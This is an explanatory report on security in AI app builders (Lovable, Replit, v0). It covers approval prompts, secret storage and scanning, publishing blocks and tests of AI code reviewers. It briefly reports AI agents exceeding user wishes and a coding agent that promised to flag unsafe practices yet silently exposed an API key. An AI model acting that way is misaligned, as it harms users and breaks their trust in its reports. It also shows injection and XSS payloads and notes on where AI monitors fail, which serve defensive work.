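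People who want to keep prompts can answer that at 89%, 116 of those 1,053 commands still get through. In an earlier Anthropic test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those misses, it had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Deleting a clinic's live bookings is surely such a change.

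One compromise is to ask for approval only before actions that can't be undone. Salesforce has a similar option that lets its agent use outside tools more freely. Deploying and deleting still need approval unless the user changes the setting for a specific tool, according to Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*. Developers appear to want this kind of pause. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% asked for a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

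The compromise depends on sorting actions correctly. A check that relies on a tool's name may miss a deletion, so the user never gets the chance to refuse it. Showing fewer prompts may not be enough either. Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. A card that looked different from the routine ones and listed the affected patients might well do better, but none of these studies tested one in an app builder.

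Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that some experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. This works only if the user is watching and can recognize a problem. Replit tells its users to treat approval of publishing, secret changes and outbound calls as "a real review, not a click-through". That is good advice, but users still need to know enough to review what they are approving.

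Often the platform could avoid asking for approval by making the action reversible. If the booking app marked appointments as deleted but kept them for 30 days, the agent could clear out the test bookings without asking, and the owner could restore Mr. Testa's when he turned up on Thursday morning. A refund or a text message to every patient can't be undone this way, so those are the actions for which she most needs a prompt she can understand.

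## How secrets are stored and detected

Undoing a change to an app doesn't make a leaked payment key private again. App builders therefore store secrets in a protected place and run detectors to find any that end up elsewhere. Storage is similar across platforms, but the detectors differ in what they examine and when. Descriptions are as of autumn 2026 unless otherwise dated.

### The safe path for a payment key

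The clinic owner asks Lovable to make her app charge a deposit for each booking. The app needs the secret key to her Stripe account, so Lovable opens a secure form in the project chat. The form names the secret, such as `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY`, and the message above it explains why the app needs the key and where to find it. An example shows the expected format. If her entry doesn't match that format, perhaps because she copied the wrong key, she sees a warning but can still submit it.

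Lovable encrypts the key and keeps it outside the app's code. The storage is write-only, so she can replace or delete the key but can't display it again. When a server function runs (Lovable calls these Edge Functions), the platform supplies the key as an environment variable, a named value that a running program can look up:

```
const key = Deno.env.get("STRIPE_SECRET_KEY");
```

The code contains the name of the key but not its value. When a patient clicks "Pay deposit", the server function looks up the key, makes the charge and returns only a confirmation to the browser.

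Replit also encrypts secrets and passes them to the app as environment variables, but users can display a stored value by clicking an eye icon. Apps published as static files can't use Replit's secrets, presumably because they have no server code to read them. v0 stores its variables on Vercel, the hosting company that makes v0, with separate values for the published app, previews and development. The clinic could use a Stripe test key in previews and the live key only in the published app.

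Encryption protects the stored copy of a key, but any code that can use the key can also print it. On Replit, organization members who aren't owners can't view secret values in the Secrets tool, but Replit acknowledges that they can print them from the code. Lovable's write-only storage has a similar limit. If the agent wrote a function that returned the Stripe key along with the confirmation, every patient who paid would receive the key, even though nobody could view it in the settings.

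### How the key ends up in browser code

The simplest mistake is hardcoding, which means writing a key directly into a source file. Anyone who can read the code then has the key, even if it is in a server function that visitors can't see. Replit warns that users can expose hardcoded keys by sharing a project, putting the code in a public repository or showing it in a live stream.

The key can also reach the browser through a badly named variable. Before an app goes online, a build tool packs its source code into compact files, called bundles, for visitors' browsers. Vite, the build tool behind Lovable's `VITE_` variables, can read settings from a file called `.env`:

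```
VITE_STRIPE_SECRET_KEY=sk_live_...
DB_PASSWORD=...
```

According to Vite's *Env Variables and Modes*, browser code can read variables whose names begin with `VITE_`, and the build writes their values into the bundle. The database password has no prefix, so it stays out of the bundle. Next.js, the web framework v0 uses, does the same with names that begin with `NEXT_PUBLIC_`. Both prefixes are properly used for values such as the booking page's publishable database key. But if browser code can't read the payment key, an agent trying to get the page working may add the prefix, which clears the error by exposing the key. Vercel reports that language models often put credentials in `NEXT_PUBLIC_` variables.

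Lovable blocks part of this route by rejecting any secret whose name begins with `VITE_` and telling the user to define it in `.env` instead. That advice is correct for a publishable key, but an owner who followed it with a misnamed payment key would put the key into the bundle. The key would also end up in the project's repository, because Lovable needs `.env` there to build the app. Next.js advises developers almost never to commit these files, so general tutorials may contradict Lovable's instructions. The owner should instead remove the prefix from the payment key's name, save the key in Secrets and have a server function use it.

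Vite's `define` setting can expose a key even if its name has no prefix. It replaces an expression in the code with a fixed value during the build:

```
define: {
  'process.env.STRIPE_SECRET_KEY':
    JSON.stringify(process.env.STRIPE_SECRET_KEY)
}
```

If browser code refers to `process.env.STRIPE_SECRET_KEY`, Vite replaces the reference with the actual key, even though the expression looks like code that reads a secret safely on a server.

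In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a physician and product manager described such a case on Google's developer forum. The user was building a medical app with Google's coding agent Antigravity and had told it to flag unsafe practices. By this account, the agent agreed, then used `define` to put a key for Google's Gemini models into the browser code without a warning. Someone found the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. The post presents its code as representative of what the agent wrote, and nothing in the post independently confirms the cause or the amount. The user accepted responsibility for deploying the app.

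A key inserted during the build is hard to catch by reading source files, because they may contain only the name of the variable that holds it. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined about 10 million websites of all kinds for working keys to 14 services. Of the exposures it found in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in compiled bundles. A detector that examines the finished bundle can find such a key, but only after the agent has made the mistake that exposed it.

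### How detectors recognize a key

Many services give their keys a recognizable format. Stripe's live secret keys begin with `sk_live_`, so a simplified search pattern could be:

```
sk_live_[0-9A-Za-z]{24,}
```

This matches the prefix followed by at least 24 letters or digits. A distinctive format makes detection fairly reliable, but a scanner can still miss a key if it doesn't recognize where the key ends. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, with 16 characters that commonly follow keys in real code. It missed keys when they were followed by any of 8 of these characters. A pattern will also miss a password the clinic owner made up, because such a password has no standard format.

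Loose patterns cause false alarms. Demir and colleagues used TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, whose pattern for GitHub tokens matches any 40 hexadecimal characters, which can include tracking IDs and file fingerprints. The pattern flagged about 1.9 million strings, and the researchers confirmed 119 of them as working tokens. The pattern for Stripe keys was much more accurate, with 277 working keys among 654 matches, and most of the others seem to have been real keys that their owners had already revoked.

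A correctly detected key may still be harmless to expose if it is publishable. Vercel lists Google Maps and reCAPTCHA among the keys v0 most often stopped from reaching browser code. Both services have keys that normally appear in the browser, so some of these blocks may not have prevented a leak.

Detectors can also measure how random a string is, usually by calculating its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of 16 different characters scores 4.0 bits per character. The password "Summer2026" scores 2.92, about the same as the ordinary word "appointment", which scores 2.91. A detector with a threshold of 3.5 would flag the 16-character string but miss the password. It would also flag many harmless random strings, such as booking IDs. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) attributed false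 alarms to overly general patterns and poor entropy calculations.

Context helps separate passwords from ordinary words and payment keys from booking IDs. A value that the code stores in a variable called `password`, or sends to Stripe in an authentication header, is probably a secret. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a language model that examines how the code uses a suspicious value. In GitHub's own test, the model removed about 76% of alerts that customers had confirmed as false. Since the test set contained only false alarms, the figure doesn't show how many real secrets the model would wrongly dismiss.

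Relying on context can also cause misses. An Amazon Web Services key works only with a companion secret, so some detectors look for both. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing*, TruffleHog found every Amazon key that had its companion beside it but none that stood alone. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*, GitHub won't report such a pair if the two halves are in different files. Bundling can remove useful context too, because it often shortens variable names.

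The most direct way to test a suspected key is to try it. According to GitHub's *About validity checks*, GitHub sends the key to the service that issued it, usually with a request that only reads data, and reports the key as active, inactive or unknown. Demir and colleagues used similar checks to reduce roughly 2 million candidates to 1,748 working keys. An "unknown" result may only mean that the service blocked the request or was too busy to answer. An inactive key doesn't work now, but someone may have used it before its owner revoked it.

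An app builder that already stores the clinic's Stripe key could skip most of this guesswork by searching the finished bundle for that exact value. Netlify, a web hosting company, searches the code and build output before publishing for the value of each variable its customers mark as secret, including versions in two common encodings, and stops the build if it finds one. This would catch a key that `define` had inserted but miss one the owner had pasted into the code and never stored, so Netlify also has a general detector for unmarked secrets. Lovable, Replit and v0 don't mention an exact-value search in their descriptions of secret storage and security checks.

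All of these methods miss some keys. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) describes apps that encrypt their keys but include the decryption key in the same bundle. The decrypted secret appears only when the app runs, so a scanner that reads the files misses it, but an attacker can decrypt it. In Gorijala's test on 194 secrets from one organization, the best file-only scanner found 36.6%.

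### Where platforms look for leaked keys

The earlier a platform finds a key, the fewer copies of it there are. Each row below covers one point at which a leaked key might be found.

| Detection point | What the detector examines | Response to a key | Stated technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable, project chat | The user's message | Helps store it as a secret | None |
| Replit, agent's edits | Files the agent changes | Not stated | None |
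| v0, before deployment | Generated code and `NEXT_PUBLIC_` variables | Warns the user; Vercel also describes blocks | Analysis of how the code uses `NEXT_PUBLIC_` variables |
| GitHub, public repositories | Code in the repository | Alerts the owner, blocks some uploads and reports some keys to their issuer | Known formats, entropy, context and validity checks |

When a user pastes a key into Lovable's project chat, Lovable detects it and helps store it in Secrets instead of in the code. If Lovable recognizes the key's service, it also offers to set up a connection to that service, with the key already filled in. It saves the key as a project secret when the user sends the message, even if they don't set up the connection. Lovable's ability to recognize the service suggests that it compares keys with known formats, but the company doesn't say so.

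This is useful protection for someone who doesn't know where keys belong, but Lovable tells users in its FAQ never to paste keys into chat or code. The FAQ's menu path for Secrets looks older, so the FAQ may predate the current feature. The advice is still sound, because everyone with access to the project can read its chat, and Lovable doesn't say whether it removes the key from the message after storing it. Replit gives the same advice because its agent can use a key without seeing it, and because pasting one "turns a managed secret into an unmanaged one". The clinic owner should use the secure form and replace any live key she has already pasted into a chat that others can read.

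Replit checks for hardcoded secrets as its agent works. This could catch a payment key minutes after the agent writes it into the booking page, before anyone publishes the app. Replit calls the check lightweight and limits it to the files the agent changes. A key in an imported file might therefore go unnoticed until the agent edits that file. The results don't appear as a separate report in Replit's Security pane, so the owner can't use the pane to confirm that Replit checked a particular file.

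v0 combines checks on the code it generates with checks before deployment. In an undated post, apparently from mid-2025, Vercel claimed that these had blocked thousands of deployments with exposed secrets. As of August 2026, v0's *Security* mentions a warning about risky `NEXT_PUBLIC_` variables and says the agent can move the affected code to the server. A warning at this point is still in time to keep a key away from visitors, provided the owner understands it and the key hasn't already gone out in an earlier release.

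GitHub examines code after it leaves the app builder. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) explains that the service finds secrets with a recognizable structure using fixed patterns and checks such as entropy, and uses AI to find passwords and other secrets without that structure. Scanning is automatic and free for public repositories, but most private repositories need a paid plan. If the clinic owner syncs her app to a private repository on a free account, she shouldn't count on GitHub to find her Stripe key.

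In August 2026, GitHub added keys issued by Lovable to its secret scanning. GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* says that GitHub forwards any it finds in public repositories to Lovable, so that Lovable can act on them. The change covers keys to Lovable's own services, not every secret in an app built with Lovable.

GitHub's push protection feature can also stop some secrets before they enter a repository. The August update added four types of key to its default list, but Lovable's wasn't one of them. Push protection covers only the most easily identified formats, and according to GitHub it skips uploads larger than 50 MB to public repositories. A secret that gets past it may still trigger an alert later, but by then anyone watching a public repository could have copied it.

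### The gap in Lovable's automatic checks

Suppose the agent has hardcoded the Stripe key in the booking page. When the clinic owner opens Lovable's publish dialog, automatic checks examine the database's access rules, any tools the app offers to outside AI assistants without sign-in, and packages with known vulnerabilities. Lovable states that these checks don't cover keys left in the code, so the dialog could report no problems while the app sends her payment key to every visitor.

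Lovable's advanced checks do look for such keys. They scan all of the app's code and have a category called "Keys and passwords", but they normally run only when someone starts them or on a schedule, and scheduling requires an Enterprise plan. If an app lets AI assistants use its tools without sign-in, Lovable also starts the checks when the owner changes or publishes that integration, at most once a day. An ordinary booking app wouldn't trigger this.

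A workspace can close much of the gap by connecting Wiz, an outside security scanner that looks for secrets written into the code. Wiz runs whenever someone opens the publish dialog. A small clinic is unlikely to have a Wiz account, but its owner can start Lovable's advanced checks by clicking "Run checks" in the Security view. These checks cost no credits, so the main obstacle is that she has to know the automatic checks left something out.

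A workspace that blocks publishing over critical findings can still publish a problem that only an advanced check would catch, if that check hasn't run. Lovable doesn't say whether its advanced checks examine the finished bundle. A check that analyzes source code might detect a dangerous `define` setting, but one that only searches for the text of a key would miss it.

### Why a leaked key must be replaced

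If the owner finds her Stripe key in the booking page and asks the agent to delete it, the project changes but the published copy doesn't. Even after she publishes again, visitors may have the old bundle, and the project's version history may still contain the key. Old pages can also remain available in web archives for years. Demir and colleagues traced exposed keys through archived copies of websites from up to five years earlier, and the keys they found had been exposed for 12 months on average.

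Deleting the key from Lovable's Secrets doesn't help either, because it only stops her own app from using the key. Stripe will still accept it from anyone who has a copy, and only Stripe can make it stop working. When GitHub cleaned up its own repositories, it revoked or replaced exposed secrets first whenever possible, and only then considered whether to remove them from the version history. Rewriting that history can disrupt other people's work, and a revoked key left there no longer gives access to anything.

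The owner should first have the agent move the payment code into a server function. Otherwise the replacement key will go into the browser too. She can then create a new key in Stripe, save it in Lovable under the same name, publish the corrected app and make a test payment before revoking the old key. If someone is already misusing the old key, she should revoke it immediately, even though patients won't be able to pay deposits until the new one is in place.

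Changing a key stored in a `NEXT_PUBLIC_` variable doesn't update the published app, because Next.js writes the value into the bundle during the build. The owner has to build and publish again, and also remove the prefix if the key was meant to be secret. The key that Lovable issues for its built-in AI features is easier to replace, because Lovable has a "Rotate" button that creates a new key and updates the server functions automatically.

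Revoking a key stops further use but doesn't reverse charges or retrieve copied data, so the owner also needs to check her Stripe account for payments and refunds she doesn't recognize. The Google forum post recommends restricting what each key can do and setting spending limits and alerts in advance. These measures would reduce the damage even if every detector missed the leak.

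## Vulnerability scans and publishing blocks

Faults other than a leaked key can also expose a published app, such as a missing access rule on the patient table or a known security hole in a package the agent installed. App builders scan for such faults, and some can block publishing until the app's owner deals with the worst of them. Details of Lovable and Replit are as of autumn 2026 unless otherwise dated.

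### What each type of scan can see

The clinic's booking app could easily have any of the faults below. No single scan would find them all.

| Scan | What it examines | A fault it would catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database rules | Access rules and settings | A patient table with RLS off | A server function that bypasses RLS and answers anyone |
| Dependencies | Names and versions of installed packages | A calendar package with a published flaw | The same flaw in code the agent wrote itself |
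| Source code | The app's own code | A search box that puts visitors' text into a database command | RLS that someone turned off by hand in the live database |
| Simulated attack | The running app's responses | A patient who can open another patient's booking | Reasons for visits that the server copies into its logs |

The search box is a classic case. Say the clinic's app looks up bookings by phone number, and the agent wrote this:

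```
db.query("select * from bookings where phone = '" + phone + "'")
```

If a visitor types `' or '1'='1` instead of a number, the condition becomes true for every row and the database returns all the bookings. This attack is called SQL injection. Static analysis, which checks code without running it, can catch the fault because the dangerous pattern appears in the source code.

Missing code is harder to detect. For example, the agent may write a refund function that doesn't check whether the booking belongs to the signed-in patient. Each line may look normal, so a scanner that looks for fixed patterns has little to match. A language model given the whole function may detect the omission. A simulated attack can find it without examining the code, by signing in as one patient and trying to cancel another's appointment.

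Database checks have a similar weakness. They can easily flag the rule `using (true)`, but `using (clinic_id = 7)` looks like a real restriction. If every patient's row has clinic number 7, both rules give everyone access to every patient's row.

A penetration test, or simulated attack, gives the strongest evidence of a fault when the attack works. But it finds only faults that its attacks target, and only if the effects are visible from outside.

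### Lovable's automatic and advanced checks

The automatic checks in Lovable's publish dialog cover the database and packages but not faults in the app's own code. In June, Lovable (2026) said they take 10 to 15 seconds. Lovable checks for missing or overly open access rules, and it also checks file storage rules and whether the app rejects passwords that have leaked elsewhere.

The package check reports only vulnerabilities rated critical as findings, and Lovable drops some of those if they can't affect its apps or if attackers seem unlikely to use them. High and medium vulnerabilities appear only in the project's package list, according to a slightly older description by Lovable. The clinic's calendar package could therefore have a flaw rated high while the publish dialog reports no security issues.

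The advanced checks use AI to review all of the app's code. They cover seven categories, including access permissions, private data, user input and payments. They also compare the server code with the database's ownership rules, and check whether administrator actions require the right role rather than just a signed-in user. These checks are the most likely to find the clinic's carelessly written refund function. A run usually takes 3 to 13 minutes. Someone normally has to start it, except in Enterprise workspaces that schedule it weekly or monthly.

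Older guides use other names for these checks. Lovable called the automatic ones the Basic scan and later the Quick scan, and the advanced ones the Deep scan.

Lovable relies on Aikido, an outside security company, to test the running app by attacking it. Aikido's AI agents send real requests to try to break the app's sign-in and permissions, and Aikido charges for this separately. Lovable recommends running its own checks first, fixing what they find, and then using Aikido's test as confirmation before a major release.

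### Replit's scan levels and Security Agent

Replit checks every project's packages for free. When a vulnerability is added to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, Replit checks existing projects' packages against the new entry, so owners can learn of the flaw without rescanning. The small check for hardcoded secrets in files the agent changes, which Replit announced in the changelog entry *August 7, 2026*, also looks for other faults. It uses Semgrep, a static analysis tool that matches code against a library of risky patterns, so the agent can deal with likely problems before it finishes the task.

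Security Agent does the full code review and is available to paying users. Replit launched it in the changelog entry *April 24, 2026*. It combines a language model with Semgrep and HoundDog.ai, a tool that traces personal data through code. Before starting, the clinic owner can add context, such as "patients must never see each other's bookings". According to Replit, the agent then works in this order:

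1. It maps the app's routes (the addresses it responds to), its interfaces for other programs, its entry points and the paths data takes. In the booking app, this map would include the phone search and the refund function.
2. It builds a threat model, which describes how someone could attack this particular app. A stranger might want patients' phone numbers, for example, and a patient might want a refund for someone else's booking.
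3. It runs static analysis across the code. Semgrep could flag the phone search here, and HoundDog.ai could flag a line that writes the reason for a visit to a log.
4. It evaluates the findings in the context of the app. An injection fault matters more on a public page than in a script only the owner can run.
5. It writes a report for the owner to review.

The scan can take up to 15 minutes on a larger project. The owner can dismiss a finding, revise it or send it to Replit's building agent, which works on several fixes in parallel. Tessl's *Replit launches “Security Agent” to scan and fix vulnerabilities in AI-built apps* (2026) reports that users can review the proposed patches before they reach the main version of the code. Replit advises scanning again after the fixes, partly because larger projects can reveal new problems once the most severe ones are gone.

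Replit groups its scans into three levels. Replit's *Black box pen tests* describes Level 3 as the free package checks, a source-code review and a simulated attack. Level 1 appears to include only the package checks, and Level 2 appears to add the source-code review. The simulated attacker can't see the app's code and has access to the app only through a browser and network requests.

If the app uses Clerk Auth, a sign-in service, the attacker makes one pass as an anonymous visitor and another as an invented user. It creates a second invented user when it needs to test whether one account can access another's data, the flaw that should worry a clinic most. Replit doesn't describe a signed-in pass for apps that use other sign-in systems, so the owner of such a clinic app can't assume that a Level 3 scan has tested whether patients can access each other's data.

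The attacker can find addresses that no button leads to. According to the software vendor Hyrax, the attacker watches every outgoing request while exploring the app, so it may discover a forgotten server function.

Replit describes the test's target as the live preview, while Plushcap's *Black-box pen tests on Replit* describes it as a private, sandboxed copy. Either way, the test doesn't attack the published app, so it leaves the clinic's real bookings alone. But it could miss a mistake that exists only in the published version, such as a wrong production setting.

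### When a critical finding is still open

Both companies have a setting that blocks publication when a scan finds a critical fault, but a user can publish without fixing it even when the setting is on.

| Platform and setting | What happens at publication | How the app can still go live unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable, block off | The dialog shows a warning | The user clicks "Publish anyway" |
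| Lovable, block on | Publishing stops | Someone marks the finding as ignored |
| Replit, block off | Publishing goes ahead | No further step needed |
| Replit, block on | Publishing stops | Someone dismisses the finding |

Lovable's *Privacy and security settings* lists the block as available on every plan, but on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces. That exception seems to be recent, since an earlier version, *Privacy & security settings*, gave the default as "Disabled" with no exceptions. Lovable recommends turning the block on in every workspace.

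Replit explains what its setting does in each position but doesn't state the default. Enterprise organizations can require the block for all their apps. Other users can check their setting under "Advanced" in the publishing menu. In September 2025, users could turn off the whole pre-publishing scan, according to Replit's changelog entry *September 26, 2025*. Replit now describes the scan as a standard step before publishing, with the setting controlling only what happens when the scan finds a critical issue.

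Lovable's most prominent warning appears only in apps that use its built-in backend. When the user clicks "Publish", a dialog lists up to three critical findings and the number of others. "Try to fix" sends all of them to the agent without publishing the app. If the clinic owner instead asks in the project chat to publish the app, Lovable publishes it and shows her the number of unresolved critical findings, so the patient table may already be public when she reads it.

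When the publishing block is on, it also stops requests to publish from the chat, Slack and other programs. But it accepts outdated scan results, so the owner could fix one critical finding, have the agent rewrite the refund function, and publish before anything has checked the new function's logic.

The app's audience can also affect the block. If a clinic limits a staff app to its own workspace, Lovable marks some faults as warnings even though they would be critical in a public app. According to Lovable, their severity changes when someone makes the app public and reruns the advanced checks. A clinic that opens the app to patients without rerunning them could therefore get past the block with a serious fault still marked as a warning.

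On Enterprise plans, administrators can require approval before a member publishes a public app or one connected to outside services. Approvers see a note and a screenshot, which help them judge whether the app should exist, but a screenshot of the booking page would look the same with RLS on or off. According to Lovable, an approval also covers later publications until it expires or there is a change to something the policy checks, such as the audience. Lovable's examples of such changes don't include ordinary code changes, so new code can apparently be published under an old approval.

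In *Blocking deploy of security vulnerabilities is not acceptable*, a user of the hosting service Railway argues that blocking a deployment over a vulnerable package could delay an urgent fix for a worse fault that attackers are already exploiting. The user would prefer an email with a deadline, and a block only after the deadline passes.

Lovable and Replit largely avoid this problem by letting people ignore or dismiss a finding. But the Railway user's argument depends on the user understanding the app's security trade-offs, and a clinic owner often doesn't. To ignore a finding on Lovable, she has to give a reason, such as "This is intended" or "I accept this risk", but she can choose one without understanding the finding. If she runs her workspace alone, she can also turn the block off.

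### Automatic repair and its limits

Lovable's auto-fix feature, which is off by default, can repair some findings without a separate request. When it is on, Lovable tries to fix up to three of the latest eligible findings in its response to each build request. Eligible findings are critical database problems and vulnerable packages from the automatic checks. Faults from the advanced checks, including the one in the refund function, need a separate request.

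Auto-fix runs only with a build request, so the open finding would stay open if the owner published the app and never sent another message. Two of the workspace options on Lovable's earlier settings page start auto-fix only after a project is published, so people could visit the app before auto-fix has repaired anything.

Lovable limits auto-fix to findings it considers safe to repair automatically, but a correct security fix can still break an app. If the agent replaces `using (true)` on the bookings table with a rule that shows patients only their own rows, it closes the leak but may also hide every booking from the receptionist, who isn't a patient. Since Lovable's preview and published app share a database, bookings could disappear from the front desk's calendar before anyone publishes the fix. Lovable advises users to review and test every fix.

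Replit's Auto-Protect covers only packages and leaves the final decision to the owner. When a new vulnerability matches a package in the app, the agent prepares and tests a patch. According to Replit, the patch then waits in the Security pane until the owner applies it, and reaches the public app when she republishes. In April, Replit claimed that this could get apps patched within minutes of a vulnerability becoming public, but that is possible only if the owner reads the email, reviews the patch and republishes within those minutes.

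She also has to turn on two settings in advance, one for preparing patches and another for sending security emails. If she turns on only the first, a patch could wait for months in a pane she never opens. Replit bills the agent's work on these patches like any other work. Its scans cover packages for six languages, but its automatic package repairs focus on Node.js.

Users can start repairs themselves on both platforms. Lovable gives each account ten free fixes, and each one becomes available again 24 hours after it is used. Additional requests cost credits.

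### Agents that write, judge and repair

On these platforms, AI writes the app, reviews it and repairs what the review finds. If a model assumes that signing in is enough to protect a booking, it may write a refund function that doesn't check whose booking it is. A reviewer with the same assumption would pass the function, and a model repairing it with that assumption might only add a second sign-in check. Neither company says in its descriptions of these scans whether the same model writes and reviews the code. Hyrax says that in Replit's Level 3 scan, the agent produces the fix under the same constraints as the faulty code, so the fix needs review too.

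Replit combines the model with deterministic tools. Semgrep applies fixed rules, so the same code gets the same result every time, whatever the building agent assumed. Plushcap's *How Replit Secures AI-Generated Code*, a summary of a Replit white paper, reports that AI-only scans gave inconsistent results for code that did the same thing, and that the results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Replit has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the combined approach, but the problem is plausible in any system whose output varies from run to run.

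The combination still gives the language model considerable power, because Security Agent uses it to decide which findings someone could actually exploit. As Tessl explains, this can remove false alarms, and an owner who gets forty of them will probably stop reading them. But if the model wrongly decides that the phone search is harmless, Semgrep's finding doesn't help the clinic much. A safer design would keep the rejected findings visible, with the model's reason for rejecting each one.

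Rescanning helps, particularly when a fixed rule found the original fault. If the agent rewrites the phone search so that the database treats the visitor's text only as data, the Semgrep warning should disappear, but it might also disappear if the agent merely rearranged the code into a form the rule doesn't recognize. A simulated attack is a better test of the repair because it shows whether typing `' or '1'='1` still returns everyone's bookings. However, an AI chooses which attacks to try, so a clean result can't rule out attacks it didn't try.

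When a user dismisses or explains a finding, Lovable stores this in a "security memory" that both the scanner and the coding agent use. This can stop the scanner from repeatedly flagging a table that is meant to be public, such as the clinic's opening hours. But if the owner misunderstands a warning and marks an open patient table as intended, both agents may assume that the table is meant to be open.

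Lovable reported in June that security memory reduced ignored findings by about 20% in its testing and made scans more accurate. The reduction could mean that the scanner raised fewer false alarms or that it stopped reporting some real faults. The published figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Who is responsible for what

Replit uses a table to divide responsibilities between itself and the user. The company takes responsibility for generating the code, running the agent and securing the servers. It makes the user responsible for reviewing that code, deciding who can access what, testing the app against attacks and complying with laws on health data. Replit detects vulnerable packages in published apps, and the user must fix them. The user must also lead the response to any incident that starts in their app.

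Replit defends this division by arguing that only the user knows what "fixed" means for their app. This is partly right, because a scanner can't check that the receptionist sees every booking and the accountant sees only the payments unless the owner has specified those rules. The argument is much weaker for code review. Replit tells users to read the agent's code, especially the parts that handle sign-in and data, but many of its customers can't read code.

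Lovable gives its users a similar responsibility but a more reassuring message. In its June announcement, Lovable told people building alone, "You don't need to know what RLS policies are". It promised to scan their apps automatically and fix what it could, although auto-fix was opt-in. An owner who relied on the announcement might never turn on auto-fix or run the advanced checks, but would still be responsible for a leak.

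A non-programmer can do some of the assigned work well. The clinic owner can list who may see each kind of information and give that list to the agent as context for a scan. She can choose a private or password-protected release on Replit until the app is ready. She can also test the app without reading code by creating two invented patients, booking an appointment as the first, and trying to open the address of that booking page as the second. If the booking appears, the app has a serious fault.

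If it doesn't appear, the app may still be unsafe, because an attacker can call the database or a server function without opening the page. She doesn't have the skills to test for that, or to decide whether a finding about the refund function is a false alarm. She can do some of the testing with a simulated attack that signs in as two different patients. Because the app holds medical information, she should also pay a security professional to review it before the first real patient signs up. Both companies make her responsible for that review, but neither describes a check that would block publishing if she skipped it.

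## Controlled tests of app builders and their scanners

Some controlled tests measure how reliably a scan finds a fault the tester already knows about, while others count the faults in apps that AI tools have just written. Most are small, and most come from companies that sell security products or compete with the tools they tested.

### Identical code scanned ten times

The Replit white paper that found AI-only scans inconsistent is Dawei Feng's *Securing AI-Generated Code*, published in January 2026. It compared Replit's scanner with the AI-only scans in two competing app builders. Feng didn't name the competitors. Each scan ran ten times on identical code. Sowers (2026), in *Why AI Can't Audit Its Own Code, and What Should*, gives these results:

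| Fault in the test code | Replit | Competitor A | Competitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | Found | Found when the prompt asked about it, but not consistently | Missed |
| Secret in a variable | Found | Missed | Found |
| Secret in the page's text | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Package with a known flaw | Found | Missed | Missed |

Cross-site scripting (XSS) lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. In the stored form, the app saves the attacker's code and later delivers it to other users. Suppose a patient types this into the clinic's booking form as the reason for a visit:

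```
<img src="x" onerror="alert('hello')">
```

React, a common toolkit for building web pages, normally displays this as harmless text. But to let patients use bold type, the agent might display the field through a React feature called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which makes the browser treat the text as part of the page. When the receptionist opens the booking, the image fails to load and the browser runs the code after `onerror`. This example only shows a greeting, but an attacker's version could read every booking the receptionist can see.

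The two tests with secrets used the same value in different places:

```
const key = "some_api_key";
<div>Debug: some_api_key</div>
```

Competitor B found the value in the variable but missed it in the page's text, where any visitor could read it. The name `key` probably helped, since Feng notes that renaming the variable to `myValue` could change the model's answer. However, `some_api_key` looks like a placeholder, and some scanners ignore placeholders to avoid false alarms. If the test code contained that exact text, missing it is less worrying than missing a string in the format of a Stripe key.

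The package was version 5.17.0 of a React add-on, which has a published XSS flaw that version 5.18.0 fixed. The competitors' scans all missed it for the same reason: they had no live list of vulnerable versions to check. Even a scan with that list might not be enough for the clinic owner, because GitHub's advisory rates the flaw high, not critical, so Lovable's publish dialog would apparently leave it out.

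The wording of the request also affected Competitor A's results. It often found the XSS fault when the prompt mentioned XSS and unsafe HTML, but was inconsistent when asked to "review this project for security issues". A clinic owner who has never heard of XSS would probably make a general request like this.

Replit has a commercial interest in the result, and Feng calls the work an informal case study, not a benchmark. Sowers's summary isn't disinterested either, because Sowers leads growth at Pixee, which sells tools for sorting and fixing scanner findings. The choice of faults also favors Replit, because fixed rules or lists of known flaws can catch all four. None resembles the clinic's refund function, which doesn't check who owns the booking. According to Plushcap, Feng's paper concludes that language models are the better tool for business logic.

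In a post promoting the paper, Replit's chief executive, Masad (2026), claimed that adding static analysis makes current language models perform "significantly better", by "90%+ in some cases". The paper reports results for only four faults, each found, missed or found inconsistently, which seems too little evidence for such a general figure.

### How much a second scan helps

Suppose a scan misses the XSS fault in the clinic's app in one run out of three. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one run doesn't affect the chance of a miss in the next, the chance that two runs both miss it is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, and the chance that three runs all miss it is one in 27.

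But a model that fails to recognize a fault today may well fail again tomorrow. To see how much this matters, suppose the app has many faults and a single scan finds two-thirds of them on average. If one scan finds a particular fault with probability p, then n scans all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all the faults gives the share that remains undiscovered:

| Number of scans | Every fault has a 2/3 chance of discovery | Half are always found, half have a 1/3 chance | Two-thirds are always found, the rest never |
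|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 7% | 33% |

The one-in-nine figure applies only if all the faults are equally easy to find. If some are harder to find than others, a second scan helps less. If the scanner can't detect a fault at all, repeated scans won't find it.

The available evidence is closer to the right-hand column. The security company Snyk (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models check ten small JavaScript apps, five times each, and compared the results with 44 faults its own scanner had reported. Counting a fault once for each configuration that found it, the models found 158 at least once, and 134 of those (85%) in all five runs. If every fault had a two-in-three chance of being found in each run, only about 13% would be found in all five.

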